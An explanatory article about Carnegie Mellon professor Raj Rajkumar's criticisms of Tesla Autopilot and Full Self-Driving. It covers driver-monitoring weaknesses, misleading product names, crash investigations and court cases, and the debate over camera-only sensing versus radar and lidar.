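# Raj Rajkumar's criticism of Tesla Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and camera-only autonomy

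## Who Rajkumar is and what Tesla sells

Ragunathan "Raj" Rajkumar is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He has worked on self-driving cars for about two decades, and the American press often quotes him on Tesla, the electric-car maker that Elon Musk runs. He argues that Tesla lets drivers stop paying attention and that its product names encourage them to. He also argues that cars that rely only on cameras, without radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), will miss important things, and that Musk promises driverless cars that the technology cannot yet deliver.

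Most of Rajkumar's comments about Tesla are a sentence or two in a news story, mainly from 2019 to 2023. Tesla has since changed its sensors, software, prices and some product names, so an older comment may be about a product it no longer sells in the same form.

### Career and industry ties

Rajkumar earned his master's degree and doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. The university's staff profile, *Raj Rajkumar*, lists wireless networking, autonomous driving and real-time systems (computers inside machines that must respond within a fixed time) among his fields. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Raj Rajkumar* (2021), he told a Pennsylvania Senate committee that he had spent nearly two decades on technologies that improve transport safety. He was then directing Mobility21, a research centre sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. By January 2025 he was directing another, Safety21, where he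 and two doctoral students showed the transport secretary their research on getting self-driving cars safely through roadworks. The research combined computer perception with detailed maps and radio links between vehicles.

The university's best-known success in the field came in a series of contests held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across a 142-mile desert course. No vehicle finished, and Carnegie Mellon's modified Humvee got furthest, traveling 7.4 miles before getting stuck on a rock, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Three years later the university won the DARPA Urban Challenge with Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe that drove a 55-mile course autonomously. Rajkumar's part in that win is less clear. Templeton (2023), in *Debate on whether self-driving will go mainstream by 10 years*, calls him "one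 of the leaders" of the team, while a 2015 university press release credits the win to Carnegie Mellon and doesn't describe a particular role for him.

That release, *Carnegie Mellon Spinoff Ottomatika Acquired by Delphi* (Stokes and Walters, 2015), describes his later work more clearly. He led work on the university's next self-driving car, a Cadillac SRX that took ramps, merged onto highways and cruised at 70 mph by itself. He also led Ottomatika, a 2013 university spinoff that supplied software for self-driving vehicles. Delphi Automotive, a large maker of vehicle technology, invested in Ottomatika in November 2014. In April 2015, a Delphi car with Ottomatika's software went 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York in nine days, driving itself 99% of the time. Delphi bought the company that August. *Delphi buys CMU spinoff that makes self-driving car software* (Conti, 2015) reported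 that Rajkumar kept the sale price confidential.

Rajkumar also has ties to General Motors. In 2023, Carnegie Mellon University's *Raj Rajkumar Debate* listed him as co-director of a connected and autonomous driving laboratory that the university ran with the carmaker.

These ties account for much of Rajkumar's expertise, but they are also a possible conflict of interest. General Motors competes with Tesla for car buyers. It also owned Cruise, a robotaxi developer whose cars combined cameras, radar and lidar, an approach Tesla rejected. Ottomatika's software ran on Delphi's network of sensors. Rajkumar therefore built his career, and a company, on one side of a technical dispute that reporters now ask him to judge. That doesn't make him wrong, and such ties are not unusual in this field. Brad Templeton, who argued against him in a 2023 debate, had advised Google's self-driving team and a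 lidar company. Rajkumar's ties are a good reason to check his claims against crash investigations and court records instead of relying on his authority.

### What he thinks of self-driving cars in general

Rajkumar wants self-driving cars to succeed. He made the case for them in May 2021 before a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He said road crashes were killing about 42,000 people a year in the United States, and that researchers like him shared a mission to save those lives. He also said that more than 6 million legally blind Americans and more than a million with physical disabilities cannot drive and depend on others for every trip. Elderly people who lose their licences, he said, get stuck at home, and their mental and physical health declines quickly.

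He also put the potential market at about $7 trillion a year and warned that Chinese companies were "surging ahead", helped in part by looser rules. He asked Congress for research money, for roads and traffic systems that can communicate with cars, and for one national approach to testing on public roads. In the same testimony, he called for better monitoring of drivers and for action against misleading claims about what cars can do.

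A member of the subcommittee asked Rajkumar how far off Level 5 was. Level 5 is the top of the industry's scale, a car that can drive itself on any road and in any weather that a skilled human could manage. "At least 5 years, if not much longer," he answered. Two years later, in April 2023, Ziegler (2023) put much the same question to three experts in *When Will Cars Be Fully Self-Driving?* for the Wall Street Journal. Rajkumar was more pessimistic this time, saying that Level 5 "may in fact never be possible" or was at least many years or decades away, though this is compatible with his first answer, which gave only a minimum. He also said that "more limited but very useful solutions" would arrive sooner rather than later, so he still expected cars that drive themselves in some places.

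In that interview, Rajkumar said that treating autonomous driving entirely as an AI problem was "a red herring". People had built passenger aircraft, rail networks and spacecraft with varying degrees of autonomy and without AI. He had other tools in mind, including a radio link between cars and traffic signals that can tell a car the state of a light several hundred metres away without AI having to interpret an image. He put that range at more than five to ten times that of computer vision. He also said that AI "today" was not good enough to build autonomous vehicles, but he was speaking in early 2023, and the technology has advanced a lot since.

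He thought the public was too hard on self-driving cars in giving a single crash outsize attention. The cars had been involved in perhaps 30 deaths up to then, by his count, compared with roughly 40,000 highway deaths a year in the United States.

In July 2023 Rajkumar took the sceptical side in a formal debate with Templeton on whether self-driving cars would be mainstream within ten years. The event had separate rounds on Tesla, consumer cars and commercial uses. Speakers in such a debate are meant to take opposing sides, so his position there is weaker evidence of his views than his testimony or the interview, though it fits with both.

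### Driver assistance and automated driving

SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, defines the scale that includes Level 5. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 car has either lane centring or adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and a Level 2 car has both. Up to Level 2, the technology is driver assistance. The human must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible for what the car does.

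Automated driving begins at Level 3. Level 3 and Level 4 cars drive themselves under limited conditions, such as certain roads or certain weather. When something goes wrong, a Level 3 car can prompt a human to take over, while a Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop without help. Level 5 cars drive themselves with no limits on where or when.

Level 3 differs from Level 2 in who must watch the road, not in how skilfully the car drives. A car that handles most city junctions well is still at Level 2 if a person must supervise it, while a slow shuttle that runs up and down one street with nobody on board can be at Level 4. In his 2021 testimony, Rajkumar said that pretty much everything then on the market was Level 2, and he described a "deep chasm" between such systems and full autonomy. Much of his quarrel with Tesla is about whether its customers know that their cars are not fully autonomous.

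### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Autopilot is the simpler of Tesla's two systems. It is a Level 2 system that combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which matches the speed of the car in front, with Autosteer, which uses lane markings to keep the car in its lane. The driver had to stay alert, with hands on the wheel, and be ready to step in at any moment, as TechSpot explained when Tesla withdrew the package.

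For nearly seven years, Tesla included basic Autopilot with every car it sold. In January 2026 it removed Autosteer from the standard equipment on new cars, leaving only the cruise control, Electrek (2026) reported. Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States* described the change as the end of Autopilot in that country. Tesla dropped the package in Canada as well. In Europe, Autopilot was still standard on new cars in mid-2026, according to Tesla's Irish website. The Autopilot that Rajkumar discussed between 2019 and 2023 was the standard system that came with the car.

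Full Self-Driving, or FSD, does much more. Once the driver sets a destination, the car changes lanes, follows the route through forks and roundabouts, stops at intersections, makes turns, and enters and leaves highways. It works on city and residential streets, and it can park. The driver can turn FSD on at any speed below 85 mph and turn it off by braking or taking the wheel.

The driver's duties have not changed with the car's abilities. In its American instructions, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla tells owners to start the system by tapping a button labeled "Start Self-Driving". Tesla also writes there that the features require active supervision and do not make the car autonomous. Drivers must remain attentive and are responsible for speed and control at all times, and Tesla warns them, "Do not become complacent." FSD in an ordinary customer's car is therefore Level 2 driver assistance,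 however much of the trip the software handles.

Tesla now calls the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States and "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla made the European change in October 2026, after Germany's transport ministry called the old name misleading.

Tesla has also changed how it sells FSD, which was a $10,000 add-on in July 2021. It stopped selling FSD for a single payment in February 2026, and American customers now subscribe for $99 a month, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Subscriptions* page. Tesla says that 75% of the new cars it delivered in North America in the third quarter of 2026 included FSD, up from 55% the quarter before (Stumpf, *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*). The company also reports 1.74 million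 active subscriptions worldwide, but Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla FSD 'subscriptions' hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk's pay package wants* that this figure includes people who bought FSD outright.

Tesla has promised unsupervised FSD in customers' cars but has not yet delivered it. On its October 2026 earnings call, it said this would come in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). One offer goes further: on 13 November 2026, Tesla invited a limited group of customers to order a Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, for personal use. The car costs $29,990 plus a compulsory $299 a month, and owners may use it only within areas that Tesla sets and can change (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription*). Because of that restriction, the car could be Level 4 at most.

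### Cameras, radar and lidar

A camera captures colour, shape and writing, so software can use its pictures to read a road sign or tell a red light from a green one. It doesn't measure distance, so software has to work that out from the pictures. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* described two ways of doing this in July 2021. One compares the views from two cameras set well apart and calculates the distance by triangulation. The other trains a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on huge numbers of images to pick up cues such as perspective and shading. Kilian Weinberger, a computer vision researcher at Cornell, thought Tesla probably used the second method because its front cameras sit too close together for the first. Learned cues can mislead. For example, the head of a company that sells the two-camera method told the magazine that an adult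 at 50 metres and a child at 25 metres can look much the same size.

Radar and lidar measure distance directly. A radar sends out radio waves and times the echo to find an object's distance, while a shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching or moving away. Radio waves pass through fog and rain well, but the picture they return is coarse, so a radar may detect an obstacle without showing what it is. Lidar times pulses of laser light instead. Light travels about 300 million metres a second, so a pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has travelled 60 metres there and back, and the object is 30 metres away. Many such pulses build up a precise three-dimensional map of the surroundings. Rajkumar told the Wall Street Journal in 2023 that lidar copes with moderate rain and snow but was still on the expensive side. He wants cars to have cameras, radar and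 lidar so that one can catch what another misses.

Tesla instead removed radar from its cars in steps. It left radar out of Model 3 and Model Y cars built after 27 April 2021, according to Fortune (2021). That July it released a version of FSD that ignored radar and used only the cameras. It dropped radar from the larger Model S and Model X in 2022, according to Fierce Sensors' *Tesla formally ditches ultrasonics for its vision sensing approach*. According to Electrek (2022), Tesla reasoned that roads suit human drivers, who navigate by sight, and that radar data would only pollute a system built to do the same. Tesla capped Autosteer at 75 mph in cars without radar until May 2022.

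Tesla removed ultrasonic sensors next. These sensors time the echo of a sound wave, and cars use them mostly for parking and for detecting objects very close by. In October 2022 Tesla stopped fitting the 12 bumper sensors in Model 3 and Model Y cars built for North America, Europe, the Middle East and Taiwan, and it said the Model S and Model X would follow in 2023, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Removes Ultrasonic Sensors From Autopilot* (2022). Tesla's robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025, rely on cameras alone, according to Electrek (2026).

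## Driver attention, product names and the Autopilot crashes

Rajkumar argues that Tesla lets drivers stop paying attention. In his account, a car that drives well for a long time leaves the driver with nothing to do, so attention fades. The car's check on driver attention is too weak to catch the lapse, and a name such as Autopilot suggests that watching is unnecessary. When the car then encounters something its software can't handle, the driver is not ready.

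Rajkumar has said much more about Tesla's weak check on driver attention than about its product names. Other experts criticized the names earlier and more bluntly.

### The weak check and the name

The fourth recommendation in Rajkumar's May 2021 testimony to Congress covered driver monitoring and misleading labels but did not name Tesla. At the hearing, he described a camera above the steering wheel that would watch the driver's face for closed eyes or a drooping head, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Promises and Perils* (2022). If the driver ignored the car's alerts, the car would slow down, turn on its flashers, pull over and stop. He said this could work in Level 2 cars and that the technology existed or could be ready fairly quickly.

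Others at the hearing were more direct. Jason Levine, who ran the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, said that Tesla in particular called its technology autonomous when it wasn't. Gus Bilirakis, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that descriptions such as "autopilot" can mislead buyers.

Three months later Rajkumar criticized Tesla by name. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls, had just opened a formal investigation of Autopilot. Rajkumar told Tom Krisher of the Associated Press that the investigation was long overdue and that its top priority should be Tesla's failure to monitor drivers effectively. Teslas checked whether drivers were paying attention by sensing pressure on the steering wheel. "It's very easy to bypass the steering pressure thing," he said, adding that people had been discussing the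 problem for years. He also wanted NHTSA to investigate the test version of FSD.

A steering sensor detects force on the wheel, but not where the driver is looking. A driver can satisfy it by resting one hand on the wheel while reading a phone, or by hanging a weight from the rim. Rajkumar's description was slightly out of date by then, because Tesla had begun using a cabin camera to monitor drivers in some cars in May 2021. Many older Teslas had no such camera and still relied on the steering sensor.

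Steven Shladover, who researched automated driving at the University of California, Berkeley, told Greenemeier (2016), in *Deadly Tesla crash exposes confusion over automated driving*, that terms like "autopilot" and "self-driving" encourage people to think the systems are more capable than they are. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, tested this idea in late 2018 by asking 2,005 drivers what they thought was safe to do while using various systems. Sumagaysay (2019), in *Study*, reported that "Autopilot" was the name most likely to make people think a behaviour was safe, for every behaviour in the survey, including taking both hands off the wheel. The survey measured what a name suggests to the general public, so it can't show how Tesla owners behave once they have read the warnings and driven the car for a month.

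In 2016, Chris Urmson, who then directed Google's self-driving project, told Congress that Google had seen in its own tests that people can't always be trusted to "dip in and out" of driving when the car encourages them to relax. Google had given up on driver assistance in 2013 and worked only on cars that would need no driver.

### The early crashes

The first widely known Autopilot death happened on 7 May 2016 in Williston, Florida. A lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S, and neither Autopilot nor the driver, Joshua Brown, braked. Tesla said neither had detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky.

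Rajkumar's comments on that crash were mostly about sensors, but he also made a prediction about drivers. *Tesla fatal crash is setback to autonomous cars* (Lever, 2016) quoted him saying that the one positive side of the tragedy was that "people who use technologies like this will pay attention to the road". That turned out to be too hopeful. In the same article, Mary Cummings, who led a laboratory on humans and automation at Duke University, said Tesla should have known that drivers often ignore warnings to stay vigilant, a view that has held up better than Rajkumar's.

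In January 2018 a Model S on Autopilot was following a large vehicle in a carpool lane in Culver City, California. Fortune (2019) reported that when the vehicle ahead changed lanes, the Tesla sped up and hit a parked fire engine at 31 mph. The driver said he had been looking forward but had not seen the engine in time, which an eyewitness disputed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can only recommend changes, blamed the driver's over-reliance on the system and a design that let him disengage from driving for too long.

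Two months later Walter Huang died in Mountain View, California, when his Model X hit a highway divider. He had used Autopilot continuously for the last 18 minutes and 55 seconds, according to IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (2018). The NTSB later concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. The crash fits the argument closely, because Autopilot had driven without trouble until it steered into the divider with nobody watching.

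### Gardena

Rajkumar took a bigger risk in commenting on a crash in Gardena, a suburb of Los Angeles. On 29 December 2019, a Model S left a freeway at high speed, ran a red light and struck a Honda Civic, killing the two people inside. Days later, before the authorities had determined whether Autopilot was on, he said it probably was.

He also speculated, according to Global News' *Tesla’s Autopilot system faces increased scrutiny after 3 crashes, 3 deaths*, that the car mistook the exit ramp for a freeway lane, perhaps because the line into the ramp was easier to see than the one along the freeway. Lane lines had confused Autopilot before. He suggested that the driver may also not have been paying close attention. "No normal human being would not slow down ..." he said.

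Rajkumar was right that Autopilot was on. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin George Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022), in *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash involving Autopilot*, wrote that Riad appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash in which a partially automated driving system was in use. Riad, a 27-year-old limousine driver, pleaded not guilty, according to the Associated Press' *Felony Charges Are First in a Fatal Crash Involving Tesla’s Autopilot*. ABC7's *Driver must stand trial for deadly Tesla crash in Gardena, judge rules* reported that a judge ordered him to stand trial. He later pleaded no contest and received probation.

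Rajkumar's theory about the lane lines is still a guess, because the criminal case settled who was legally to blame but did not establish why the car took the ramp.

In the same interview he compared Tesla with General Motors, whose system used a camera to monitor drivers and shut off if they looked away from the road. "Tesla is nowhere close to that standard," he said. His ties to General Motors are a reason for some caution about the comparison, but the difference between the systems was real. He also predicted more deaths in Teslas if NHTSA failed to act. More deaths did follow, though that was likely given how many cars Tesla was selling.

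### NHTSA's investigation, 2021 to 2024

NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after identifying 11 crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas using Autopilot or Traffic-Aware Cruise Control hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Many of the scenes were marked by flashing lights, flares or cones. The crashes killed one person and injured 17. The investigation covered 765,000 cars, nearly every Tesla sold in the United States since the start of the 2014 model year. NHTSA said it would examine how Tesla monitors drivers and enforces their attention, as Rajkumar wanted, and how well the software detects objects.

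His complaint that the investigation was overdue had some merit. The NTSB had already recommended that NHTSA require better driver monitoring and restrict Autopilot to conditions where it could work safely, and NHTSA had done neither. After a 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in which a Model 3 drove under a crossing lorry, the NTSB unusually named NHTSA's lax regulation as a contributing cause.

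On 8 June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before it seeks a recall. It had by then broadened the investigation to whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled just over two million cars in December 2023. It did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but agreed to release a software update with more prominent alerts, extra checks when drivers used Autosteer away from highways, and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

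NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) counted 467 crashes and 54 injuries. Some reports gave 13 deaths and others 14. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* explains that there were 13 fatal crashes, one of which killed two people.

The coverage also cites a much larger total, the 956 reported crashes NHTSA started with, in which 29 people died. NHTSA set 489 of these aside. It said another vehicle was at fault in 165 crashes, there was too little evidence to judge 131, and in 81 Autopilot was not fully on or had nothing to do with the crash. Those three groups account for 15 of the 29 deaths, and NHTSA linked the other 14 to Autopilot.

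Other totals differ in scope. Krisher (2022), in *Tesla cars involved in 10 of the 11 new crash deaths*, covered four months of reports on all carmakers' automated systems. *List of Tesla Autopilot crashes*, filed as testimony with Oregon's legislature, gives 65 reported deaths up to October 2025, more than a year after NHTSA stopped counting. Somebody has attributed each of these deaths to Autopilot, but investigators have not confirmed every attribution.

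NHTSA sorted the 467 crashes into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path. In 111, the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer and the car left the road, and in 145 the car left a slippery road. Rajkumar's argument best fits the 211 frontal crashes, which accounted for all 14 deaths. NHTSA also found 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, which is plenty of time for a driver watching the road to brake. In 19 of those, it was visible for ten seconds or more.

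NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with a permissive system. Autopilot also tended to switch off when drivers adjusted the steering themselves, which discouraged them from staying involved. The agency criticised the name too, because it suggests that the driver is not in control, while rival companies used words such as "assist". The Washington Times (2024) quoted the agency's finding of a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

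These findings most strongly support Rajkumar's criticism of the weak check on driver attention, and NHTSA's criticism of the product name went further than his. The findings don't show how many of the crashes a better camera or a plainer name would have prevented.

NHTSA also doubted the remedy, so when it closed the first case it opened another to check whether the recall had worked. Drivers had crashed after receiving the update, and Tesla had since made further changes that it left out of the recall. Safety experts told Krisher (2024) that NHTSA could ask for more fixes, limit where Autopilot works or even make Tesla disable it.

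Tesla tightened its monitoring in 2024 by relying more on the cabin camera in FSD and less on the steering wheel, much as Rajkumar had recommended. But in December 2025 Musk said that the latest FSD would let drivers text, depending on the traffic around them, which would limit the benefit of a camera that can detect phone use.

### Tesla's reply

Tesla's first answer is that it tells drivers to pay attention. After the 2016 crash, it said that Autopilot was off by default and that drivers who turned it on saw a warning to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. After the NTSB's findings on Culver City, it said that the car repeatedly reminds drivers to stay attentive and stops them using Autopilot if they ignore the warnings. Tesla went further in the Mountain View case and said that Huang was at fault and Autopilot was not, as Korosec (2018) reported in *Tesla Blames Driver in Latest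 Fatal Model X Crash*.

The law partly favors Tesla. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it reminded the public that every state holds human drivers responsible for operating their vehicles, and the Gardena prosecution shows that drivers can face criminal charges. Some drivers also behaved recklessly. Police caught people using Autopilot while drunk, and one man rode down a California highway in the back seat.

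Both the driver and the car's design can be at fault in a crash. David Friedman, a former acting head of NHTSA who was then at Consumer Reports, argued in January 2020 that some drivers would foreseeably stop paying attention, and that a system that doesn't allow for this is defective. Carmakers design for other foreseeable mistakes, which is why cars have seat-belt alarms. NHTSA reached a similar view in 2024, when it blamed driver misuse for the crashes but also found that Tesla's weak monitoring had made the misuse easier.

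Tesla also answers its critics with crash statistics. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot technology, one for every 993,000 miles in Teslas without it, and a national average of one for every 702,000 miles. By those figures, a car using Autopilot crashes about one-ninth as often per mile as the average American car.

Tesla's headline figures compare different kinds of driving. People use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are no junctions or pedestrians and crashes per mile are much rarer. Suppose a driver crashes once every 2 million miles on highways and once every 500,000 miles in town. If she uses a system for all her highway driving and never in town, she will go four times as far between crashes with it on, even if it does nothing for safety. The national average also includes old cars without automatic braking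 and crashes too minor to meet Tesla's definition. A fair test would compare the same kind of car on the same kind of road with the system on and off, which Tesla's figures do not do.

Tesla's critics have to be careful with numbers too. In the first batch of driver-assistance crash reports that NHTSA collected from all carmakers, Teslas accounted for 273 of 392 crashes. The Daily Upside pointed out that Tesla had about 830,000 cars with these systems on American roads, while General Motors had about 34,000. Adjusting for fleet size shrinks the gap but doesn't close it. Tesla had about 33 reported crashes per 100,000 cars, and General Motors had about six. Even that comparison is shaky, because General Motors had only two crashes, too few to give a reliable rate, and Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, so fewer of their crashes go unreported.

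### The California ruling and the Florida verdict

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, and it bars them from marketing a car as autonomous when it isn't. By January 2022 it had been reviewing Tesla for eight months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Tesla on autopilot killed two people in Gardena* (2022). That July it formally accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving and with claims about what the cars could do. Tesla replied that the state had known about the Autopilot name for years and that its failure to object amounted to approval, according to Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be*. This defence concerns fairness to Tesla and does not address whether the name misled anyone.

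In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing was deceptive. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its use of "Autopilot" before any suspension of sales. In February 2026, after Tesla had renamed FSD and withdrawn the Autopilot package, the DMV said the company had complied and would keep its licences. Tesla still sued to overturn the finding of false advertising.

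The ruling supports what Rajkumar told Congress about misleading labels. But it was based on state advertising law, so the DMV did not have to prove that the names had caused a crash.

A federal jury in Miami addressed that question more directly in August 2025. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car drove through a T-junction at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's braking.

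The jury put two thirds of the blame on McGee and one third on Tesla. It set the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company, so Tesla owed about $243 million. Jurors had heard that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and that its marketing encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much. In 2023, two California juries had found for Tesla in cases over Autopilot crashes, one of them fatal. In February 2026 the Miami trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict against Tesla aside. Tesla had said from the start that it would appeal.

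## Why he says cameras alone are not enough

A Tesla sometimes misses objects, and Rajkumar thinks this is because software that learns from pictures will always encounter some it has not learned. He therefore thinks a car should also carry radar and lidar, which can detect an object without recognising it. If he is right, the problem becomes more serious once Tesla removes the driver, because nobody is left to brake when the car misses something.

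### What he told three reporters

Rajkumar made the argument in August 2021, in the same Associated Press interview in which he criticised Tesla's driver monitoring. He said the camera system did a very good job on most objects a car meets, but had trouble with parked emergency vehicles and with lorries standing across the car's path. He blamed the training, which he said would "almost by definition" never be good enough. A neural network finds only the patterns it has trained on, and he thought Tesla's training images included too few of these scenes.

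Rajkumar's last remark goes well beyond the rest. Tesla can collect more pictures of parked fire engines if it has too few, but he was claiming that there will always be new strange scenes.

His examples also have a weakness, because most of the cars in the emergency-vehicle crashes that NHTSA was then investigating probably had radar and crashed anyway. Those crashes went back to January 2018, and Tesla began building cars without radar only in spring 2021.

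A month later, Reuters' *Is Tesla's Autopilot really safe?* (2021) quoted him saying that computer vision was "far from perfect and will be for the foreseeable future". Most of the 12 crashes then under investigation had happened after dark or in poor visibility, such as glare. The driver in the Culver City fire-engine crash told an investigator that he had been driving into the sun, and that Autopilot sometimes seemed confused by direct sunlight. Glare is a different problem from unfamiliar objects, because more training images help less when the camera has not recorded the object clearly.

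Rajkumar gave his fullest explanation in April 2023, when The Wall Street Journal asked him about "edge cases", unusual events that the software has not been prepared for. He said a neural network may or may not detect an obstacle that was missing from its training data. Radar or lidar would detect that something was there, though probably not what it was. The car could then slow down or stop, whether the obstacle was a child, a kangaroo or a pedestrian in a funny costume.

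He also said that dirt can cover a camera lens, while radar still works in bad conditions. He said companies had put their early robotaxis in places with little rain or snow because sensors struggle in bad weather. Both points help explain why he called the all-AI approach a "red herring". Engineers can measure where an obstacle is without waiting for software that can recognise every obstacle.

### One obstacle, two cars

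Suppose a rolled-up carpet lies across a highway lane at dusk, and the training data contained nothing like it.

In a camera-only car, the cameras record a carpet on a dark road as a dark shape. The neural network uses the images to estimate what the shape is and how far away it is. The car brakes if the network classifies the carpet as debris, but the network may mistake it for a shadow or a patch of fresh tarmac. The car then drives on at full speed, because it has no other sensor to correct the mistake.

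In a car with all three sensors, the camera software may make the same mistake. But lidar pulses that hit the carpet return sooner than pulses that reach the road behind it, so the three-dimensional map shows something raised across the lane. Radar may also detect the carpet, although carpet reflects radio waves much more weakly than metal does. The software still can't identify the object, but it has the object's position and rough size, which is enough to slow down or change lanes.

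The contrast is less sharp than Rajkumar made it sound. Alexandre Bayen, a Berkeley engineering professor who took part in the same 2023 interview, said that standard machine-vision tools can detect that an animal is moving, whatever kind it is. Software can also estimate depth from pictures, so a camera-only car might detect a raised shape without identifying it. But the car would use the same pictures for both tasks, so bad light could interfere with both.

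### How much a second sensor could help

A hypothetical example, not Rajkumar's own, shows why he wants several kinds of sensor. Suppose cameras miss 1 obstacle in 10,000 and lidar misses 1 in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle 1 time in 10 million (1/10,000 × 1/1,000). Adding lidar cuts the misses by a factor of 1,000, even though lidar alone misses ten times as many obstacles as cameras do.

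But camera and lidar misses may not be independent, because dense fog or heavy snow can block both sensors. If 1% of the cameras' misses have a cause that also makes lidar miss, the chance of both missing for a shared cause is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or 1 in a million. The other 99% of camera misses add only about 1 in 10 million, so the total stays close to 1 in a million.

This small overlap makes the pair about ten times worse than in the first calculation, though still about 90 times better than cameras alone. Improving the lidar's ordinary performance would now barely help. Adding radar would help more because it doesn't share the weakness.

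Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, has designed a robotaxi along these lines. According to Asterisk, it has one subsystem that can drive with cameras alone and another that can drive with only lidar and radar, and the two run in parallel.

### The price in false alarms

Extra sensors also add false positives. Suppose that over 10,000 miles the cameras report one obstacle that isn't there and the lidar reports two. A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports something will brake for nothing about three times.

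The car could instead brake only when both sensors agree. That would remove nearly all the false alarms, but the car would not brake for any obstacle that either sensor missed. With the miss rates above, it would miss about 11 obstacles in 10,000, 11 times as many as with cameras alone. The benefit of a second sensor therefore depends heavily on how the software combines the two.

Rajkumar acknowledged this drawback in the 2021 interview, saying that false positives plagued Tesla's radar and that cars would stop because it mistook overpasses for obstacles. A low-resolution radar measures distance well but height poorly, so a bridge over the road can look like a wall across it. Engineers can program the software to ignore some echoes from stationary objects, but it may then also ignore a parked fire engine. That trade-off may help explain why Teslas with radar still hit emergency vehicles.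 It also makes Tesla's decision to drop that particular radar easier to defend.

Needless braking continued after Tesla stopped using radar. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asked what the company had changed in FSD since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the system miss more real hazards.

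It is hard to say how dangerous needless braking is. On the day of that letter, NHTSA closed a separate investigation, opened in 2022, into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Two months later, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two deadly crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so the public can't tell whether a false positive stopped either car.

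### Tesla's case for cameras

Tesla argues, as it did when it dropped radar, that people drive by sight on roads that suit human eyes. "You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes," Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, told an audience at Tesla in April 2019. Lidar can't read a traffic light, so any company has to solve vision anyway, and Karpathy thought lidar gave a false sense of progress. At the same event, Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and said that anyone relying on it was "doomed".

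Tesla also argues that sensors can conflict. If radar indicates an obstacle and the cameras show an empty road, the software has to rely on one of them, and a noisy radar can make the decision worse. Musk told the journalist Fred Lambert in private messages that cameras had become so good that radar "reduces signal/noise", and that a car would be safer without it. Lambert quotes the messages in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026).

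Karpathy offered some support for this in 2021. He said that Tesla's camera-only system significantly outperformed the previous one after training on more than 1.5 petabytes of video, according to IEEE Spectrum. Tesla had added radar data to that video, so radar helped train the camera-only system.

But Musk conceded to Lambert that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He said no such radar existed, and Lambert, a frequent critic of FSD, replied by naming some. Lambert says Musk never answered that point. In those messages, then, Musk was objecting to the radar Tesla had, and his objection was close to what Rajkumar said about it. Asterisk reports that Tesla added a high-resolution radar to some cars in late 2023, but NHTSA wrote in 2026 that FSD relies exclusively on cameras.

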